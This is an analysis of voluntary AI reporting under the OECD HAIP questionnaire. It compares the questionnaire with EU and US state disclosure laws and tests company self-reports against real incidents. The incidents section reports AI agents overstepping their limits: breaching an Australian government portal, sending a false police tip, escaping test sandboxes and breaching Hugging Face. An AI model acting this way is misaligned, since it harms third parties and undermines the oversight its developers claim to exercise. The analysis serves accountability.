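Salesforce makes the strongest claim that reporting has commercial value. In a July 2026 post on the OECD's blog, its chief ethical and humane use officer, Paula Goldman, argued that differing national definitions of risk and transparency are a major obstacle to responsible AI adoption, and that a common framework can help. In an earlier post, *Building a responsible AI future*, the company wrote that business customers require trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. Salesforce has an interest in this argument because it sells AI agents to those customers.

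The argument about fragmentation is reasonable, since a company that sells in ten countries would prefer to explain itself once. But this saves the company money only if regulators or customers accept the report in place of something else. Reporting gives the company an advantage over competitors if customers choose it partly because it has reported, and neither study has an example of a customer saying so.

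Another industry post, *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, compares the reports to the standardised risk disclosures of big financial institutions. The comparison is too favourable to the AI reports, which are voluntary and contain few figures. Investors can use banks' disclosures partly because regulators require them and can punish a bank for false figures.

Companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of whether reporting has commercial value. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, so most presumably found it worthwhile, for commercial or other reasons. But Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force behind the first questionnaire had filed a report. Some of those 17 are research or testing bodies with little to sell, but Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks were also among them and still haven't filed. These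 companies know the Reporting Framework well and evidently don't see a large commercial cost in staying out. Even Preferred Networks, which gave a positive account of reporting's effect on client trust, had pledged a new report but not filed one by the end of November 2026.

Wanting a competitive advantage is also in tension with opposing rankings. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that a company with better practices gains little if outsiders can't see the difference. A company can still benefit from being on the list when its rivals aren't, but that benefit doesn't depend on how good its safeguards are, and it shrinks as more rivals join.

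So far, the evidence supports the smaller claim that a report can help a company explain itself to customers who already ask about AI risk. Testing the larger claim would not be difficult. The OECD could publish download counts for each report and ask reporting companies whether any tender or contract had mentioned their report. Someone should also survey buyers, preferably including some who chose a supplier that had never filed a report.

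## How the questionnaire compares with legal disclosure rules

Reporting to the OECD would take companies less work if they could reuse what they already do for regulators. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety centre, which in June 2026 compared HAIP 2.0 with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the EU Code of Practice. Providers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act.

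### The CeSIA mapping

In a September post on the OECD's blog, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter reported CeSIA's comparison of the questionnaire with EU requirements. CeSIA found that about 46% of the questions align strongly or partly with those requirements (58% of the 80% whose subject the requirements cover). Another 34% share a subject with the EU rules but don't align with them, and the remaining 20% have no EU counterpart.

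These percentages do not quite fit the 31 main questions, since 24 of 31 is 77% and 25 of 31 is 81%. CeSIA may have left out one question, because 24 of 30 is 80% and 14 of 24 is 58%. Or it may have counted follow-ups separately, in which case the five-part cybersecurity question could have counted as five. The 46% combines strong and partial alignment, so the share of questions that align strongly could be much smaller.

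A mapping like this requires judging whether the EU rules address the same subject as each question and how closely the two match. The second judgement is harder. For example, the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Question 27 of HAIP 2.0 also covers such marks but accepts visible labels alone, so readers could disagree about whether the alignment is strong or partial.

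Governance requirements are no easier to compare. Under the Code of Practice, providers of models that could pose risks to society as a whole must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Question 21, on who governs AI risk, matches ownership fairly well but assurance hardly at all. The EU text itself also needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to this one commitment and includes a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

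Other mappings face the same difficulty. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), which matches the AI Act's obligations to technical and organisational checks, presents its framework as a starting point to refine as regulators issue guidance. A second team could score HAIP 2.0 independently and publish how often it agreed with CeSIA, which would show how much the 58% depends on the scorer.

The 46% is the share of the questionnaire that maps to EU law, not the share of EU law that HAIP 2.0 covers. A form with a single question, on whether a company has a copyright policy, could score 100% and still omit nearly everything in the Act. Ségerie and Salter rightly suggest that companies can use evidence from EU compliance to fill in a HAIP report, since a company that had only filled in the OECD's form would have little of what the EU requires.

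Few of the 31 organisations can save much work by copying from EU files for now, because few of them provide general-purpose models. The heaviest EU obligations start on 2 December 2027 for companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many of the newcomers may therefore not have an EU file yet.

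The 20% of questions with no counterpart probably include those on usage statistics, research spending priorities and projects with a public benefit. The EU rules require some things that the OECD never requests, such as reports of actual serious incidents. Signing the Code of Practice and filing a HAIP report are both voluntary, but a company that doesn't file a HAIP report does not have to do anything in its place. A model provider that doesn't sign the Code must comply with the Act by other means, as interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains.

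### Who must report, and on what

Three American states have passed disclosure laws for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a basic template, and Illinois adds an independent audit.

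| | HAIP 2.0 | EU rules for general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 May 2026 | 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must report | Nobody | Model providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
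| Main content | Practices across seven themes | Technical documents, training data, copyright; risk tests for the largest models | Plans and assessments for catastrophic risk, incidents | Same as California | Same, plus audit findings |
| Main audience | The public | EU and national authorities, companies that build on the model | The public and the state | The public and the state | The public and the state |
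| Who checks the substance | Nobody | European Commission | No routine check | No routine check | Independent auditor |
| After a false answer | Possible removal from a public list | Possible fine | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations as of July 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Such a threshold measures danger only roughly, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model and stay below it. The EU's threshold for extra duties is one-tenth as high, and its basic duties also cover general-purpose models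 below that level.

Few of the 31 reporting organisations could meet both American tests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the obvious candidates. The laws can also apply to companies that have never filed with the OECD. Meta would be covered if it has trained a large enough model. Because the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, they could also cover Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose reports the OECD probably can't accept.

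The American laws cover a much narrower subject than HAIP 2.0. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A chatbot that leaks customers' medical records would normally fall outside this definition, though several of the OECD's questions are relevant to such a leak.

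Within that narrow subject, New York requires more than the OECD does. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. HAIP 2.0 does not require the results. New York also requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework (its published plan for managing catastrophic risk) to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas companies normally update their HAIP reports once a year.

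### What the public can see

HAIP 2.0 compares well with the EU's AI Act on openness, since the OECD publishes every report in full. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that under the Act, model providers give technical documentation to the authorities and information about capabilities and limitations to companies that build on their models. A customer who only uses a finished product may see little of either.

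New York requires large developers to publish their frameworks on their websites. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports are open to public-records requests. From 2028, however, a state office will publish anonymised incident totals, which HAIP reports can't provide.

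New York also has better rules for confidential information. A developer may black out trade secrets or security details, but must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An organisation that files with the OECD simply omits confidential information, so readers may not realise that anything is missing.

### Who checks the answers

California and New York legally require developers to publish their frameworks, and both states can punish violations. But the American law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow those frameworks.

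The EU has stronger tools. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, powers listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider must therefore expect that officials may compare its documents with the model itself.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and describes any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

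This audit is far more scrutiny than anyone gives a HAIP report, but it has weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to take notes or remove documents. State officials also receive a redacted copy. More importantly, the auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require, so a company that fully follows a lax framework could get a good audit.

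Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, large platforms publish their own risk assessments and independent auditors report on them. The auditors can reach a less favourable view than the company. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low". Its auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit products were effective enough.

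The auditors also left gaps. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the retailer Shein because the Commission was investigating them, and KPMG declined to assess several of TikTok's safeguards for the same reason. Audits can therefore provide the least information about regulators' main concerns.

### What follows a false answer

The OECD's only penalty is to take an organisation off its list. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Lawmakers cut these amounts from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so its managers would probably worry more about the lawsuit than the fine.

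New York bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires and, read literally, would cover a voluntary HAIP report too. From January 2027, a large developer that knowingly exaggerated its tests for weapons risks in an answer to the OECD could face a penalty in New York. No court has ruled on this, and it would affect very few of the reporting organisations.

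### Arguments for and against voluntary reporting

The best argument for a voluntary questionnaire is its reach. None of the three state laws would require a report from organisations such as RATP or the micro-enterprise MGOIT, both of which filed with the OECD, unless they started training enormous models. Their mistakes are unlikely to kill 50 people but can still harm passengers or customers, who have an interest in how the organisations manage AI.

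Public answers also help other organisations. The European Commission's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP* presents the reports as a benchmark that companies can use to shape their own policies. A small firm can copy a useful procedure from OpenAI's HAIP report, but it has no access to the technical file that OpenAI prepares for EU officials.

Legal penalties can also make companies cautious about what they promise. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the developer's lawyers have reason to keep the framework modest. A company can describe more ambitious plans to the OECD at little legal risk, but it can also exaggerate more freely.

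In the findings that open the amended RAISE Act, New York's lawmakers acknowledged that voluntarily publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers. But they found that some developers did not provide consistent or sufficient information, and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised. The absence of Meta and xAI from the OECD's register supports their conclusion.

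Legal disclosure rules are easier to justify than voluntary reporting for severe risks from the largest models, because a missing or false answer about those risks could matter most and the companies concerned can afford lawyers and auditors. An annual audit would make much less sense for a firm whose only AI system is a purchased chatbot. Without voluntary reporting, such a firm would probably publish no report.

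The two approaches can also work together. From 2028, large developers will have Illinois audit reports to publish, and the OECD could add a field to its questionnaire for links to them. Readers could then compare a company's own answers with an auditor's findings, at least for catastrophic risk.

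## How the self-reports compare with incidents and outside assessments

Until the first Illinois audits, which are still more than a year away, the toughest test of large developers' reports is incidents in which their AI agents acted on other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed HAIP reports in mid-2026 and disclosed such incidents the same year. Google, which filed, and Meta, which did not, also said that their AI had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Whether a developer filed a report therefore doesn't show whether it had incidents.

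### How long the companies took

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips.

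The table also includes three earlier cases, in which Anthropic's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Most of the Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. Most of the Philadelphia dates come from the police, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and the rest are from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

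| | Australian portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Three cybersecurity tests (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July | April at the earliest |
| Discovery by the developer | By 12 August | 28 September | 24 July |
| Notice to those affected | 10 September | 7 October | 27 July |
| Publication | 24 September | 9 October | 30 July |
| Event to discovery | 54 days | 72 days | About three months or more for the earliest |
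| Discovery to notice | 29 days | 9 days | 3 days |

(The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time throughout, it was 83.)

Australia waited 83 days to hear about OpenAI's incident, and Philadelphia waited 81 days to hear about Anthropic's. Anthropic took longer to notice its incident but then told the police within nine days, while OpenAI took another month to send an email after noticing its own. OpenAI's delay is harder to excuse, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later acknowledged that it should have been a lot faster, as The Straits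 Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. If Services Australia had filed a HAIP report, it could still have truthfully answered "yes" to having a way for outsiders to report incidents, despite these delays.

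The delays in the Australian case (97 days) and the Philadelphia one (83 days) look long even by the field's standards. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%. The ledger excludes unpublished incidents, so the true median could be quite different.

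Incidents are also not fully independent evidence, because the public knows of these cases largely through the developers' searches of their own records. Services Australia had not detected the breach, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. The searches can also miss cases. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that Anthropic's first review overlooked a fourth case, from January.

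### What the companies had told the OECD

Anyone who looked up either company in the OECD's register before 2 October 2026 would have found its report from April 2025.

In its 2025 HAIP report, OpenAI says it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. It also lists ways for outsiders to report problems: a vulnerability disclosure policy, a form for unexpected model behaviour, and rewards for people who find flaws. These channels bring information into the company, but they wouldn't help the owner of a website that an OpenAI agent had entered without anyone noticing.

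The report's description of testing is more relevant. OpenAI wrote that it tests certain models, such as unreleased ones, in secure environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. For advanced agents, it described real-time evaluations through systems that "track and enforce safe behavior". In July 2026, several of its models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A retrospective review after that breach uncovered the Australian incident.

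The claim about logging is fairly credible, because OpenAI could hardly have carried out the review without records. The claim about real-time monitoring is less credible, because if such monitoring had covered the agent in June, somebody should have known within hours, not 54 days later. But the passage mainly concerns deployed models, and the agent in Australia was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's statement could have been true of ChatGPT but not of this agent, and a reader in 2025 had no way of telling.

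Anthropic also answered "yes" to the question about using incident reports. When the OECD asked whether it documents the steps it takes after incidents, it referred readers to the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section of a web page. When asked about sharing incident information, it mentioned an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Neither answer fits the 2026 incidents well, because most of them happened during tests rather than after deployment, and an agreement between developers does not help a police department.

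HAIP 2.0 only partly closes this gap. It has no question specifically about notifying outsiders affected by a test. The closest is the optional part of Question 23A, which covers when an incident must be reported outside the organisation.

### Why an incident doesn't make a report false

Organisations vouch only for what they know when they submit their answers. Anthropic filed in the second quarter, before it discovered any of these incidents, though the January and April ones had already happened. OpenAI filed in the third quarter. The OECD lists only the quarter, so OpenAI could have filed before or after the discovery in August.

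Anthropic told the models in its cybersecurity tests that they had no internet access, and believed this was true, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests had left a connection open. A developer in that position could honestly but wrongly tick the HAIP 2.0 box for cutting test environments off from the internet.

An existing safeguard can also fail occasionally. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of those runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. A developer that never does such a review will have no findings from one to disclose.

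Having a procedure is also no evidence that it works quickly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers external reporting in its section on critical safety incidents. The Australian breach happened the following month, and OpenAI gave notice 29 days after discovering it, though the breach may not have counted as critical. On 16 September the company published a separate framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. These didn't include the Australian case, which OpenAI had known about for a month. Tom's Hardware points out that cases affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", which would explain the omission. According to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

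An incident can contradict a report only if the report is specific enough. "We notify affected organisations within three days of discovery" would be false for OpenAI in Australia and for Anthropic in Philadelphia, but true for Anthropic's notices in July. "We have processes for sharing incident information" is compatible with all three. This is a weakness of the reports, and it gives cautious companies a reason to stay vague.

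Outside investigators can examine more than dates. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR.

### What outside assessors found

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, studied how well 13 model providers document the effects of their models after release. Its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They looked at four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They divided these into 19 smaller processes.

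Smith (2026) summarises two main findings in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. Several leading organisations are working out what to share and how, while the rest are slow to follow. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but it doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

The first finding fits the OECD's 2025 conclusion that the big technology companies were generally further ahead. Five of the 13 providers (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) filed HAIP reports in 2026. These reports do little to address the second finding because the OECD doesn't ask for incident counts.

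A review of public documents can't reveal an incident that the company itself hasn't discovered. Anthropic didn't yet know about the January incident when the study came out in the spring. Like the Stanford index of model developers, the study measures disclosure, so a company with good safeguards and few publications would do badly.

In a November 2025 indicator sheet, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recorded "No information found" for an Anthropic framework on reporting serious incidents. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had answered the OECD's questions about incidents by pointing to its own website.

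Both can be right despite the apparent conflict. The institute credited Anthropic with regular public reports on people who misuse Claude, and with a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than a certain level. The reports cover customers' behavior and the promise depends on a model's capabilities, so neither establishes whom Anthropic tells, or how soon, when one of its own agents enters someone else's system. On that question, the assessor's blank entry matched what happened in 2026 more closely than the company's reference to a web page did.

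### What ordinary businesses report

Surveys of businesses that did not volunteer to report to the OECD give a rough idea of how unusual the 31 organisations are. BSI, the British standards body, commissioned a survey of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August 2026. Mynavi News reports that 75% had experienced an AI failure in the past year and 47% had a process for managing AI incidents, so at least 28% had a failure but no such process. BSI counts hallucinations and unsuitable chatbot replies as failures, so the 75% isn't very alarming, and it is more surprising that a quarter of the businesses noticed no failure all year.

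ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT systems, found even less preparation. In its 2026 survey, 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident, 30% had not started work on their response, and only 3% had mature written procedures (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). The exercises it meant cover incidents such as leaks of sensitive data and AI-assisted fraud, which are quite different from an agent breaking into a stranger's website.

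By comparison, 77% of the HAIP organisations with agents report specific practices for identifying the risks. The questions differ too much to measure the gap precisely, but a higher HAIP figure is what one would expect if better-prepared organisations are more likely to volunteer. The survey organisations, for their part, benefit when businesses feel unprepared, because BSI sells training and certification in AI management and ISACA owns the institute behind an AI maturity model that it recommends.

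BSI's results also give reason for caution about self-reports in general. Only 38% of the businesses had an AI governance programme, yet 65% said they had properly implemented a safe AI policy that follows recognised standards. Some may have a policy without a programme, but managers are probably also more willing to agree with a flattering general statement than to confirm that a particular structure exists.

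In Japan, 40% had a programme, about the same as elsewhere, but only 35% said they had properly implemented such a policy. Japanese managers may judge their own work more strictly. Seven of the 31 HAIP reports come from Japan, so differences between the Japanese and American reports could partly reflect how people in each country describe their work.

### Proposals for sharing incident reports

At an online meeting with leaders from more than 20 countries on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong pointed out that safety information about the most advanced models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures.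 He wanted the pilot to include near misses, as in aviation.

Starting with categories is sensible, because definitions determine which incidents get reported. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode didn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. The wiki posts would be more likely to qualify under that definition.

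Timing is the harder problem. OpenAI has promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred, but has not committed to a deadline. The company decides when it is confident, so it could again spend a month checking, as it did in August. Lehane defends this by saying that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. A short first notice followed by a full report would satisfy both.

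On the day Anthropic published its October cases, American officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

Annual HAIP reports can't replace either kind of notice, but they could record afterwards how well the notices worked. For each incident that affected an outsider, the OECD could ask when it happened, when it was discovered, when notice was given and when it was made public. The affected organisation could check at least the notice date against its own emails.

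Near misses are poorly suited to a public register, because a company that voluntarily reports them under its own name will look worse than a rival that does not. It would be better for governments and developers to share them confidentially and publish only the lessons. OpenAI already does something similar with cases from its own review, publishing only a general account unless the affected organisation chooses to be named.
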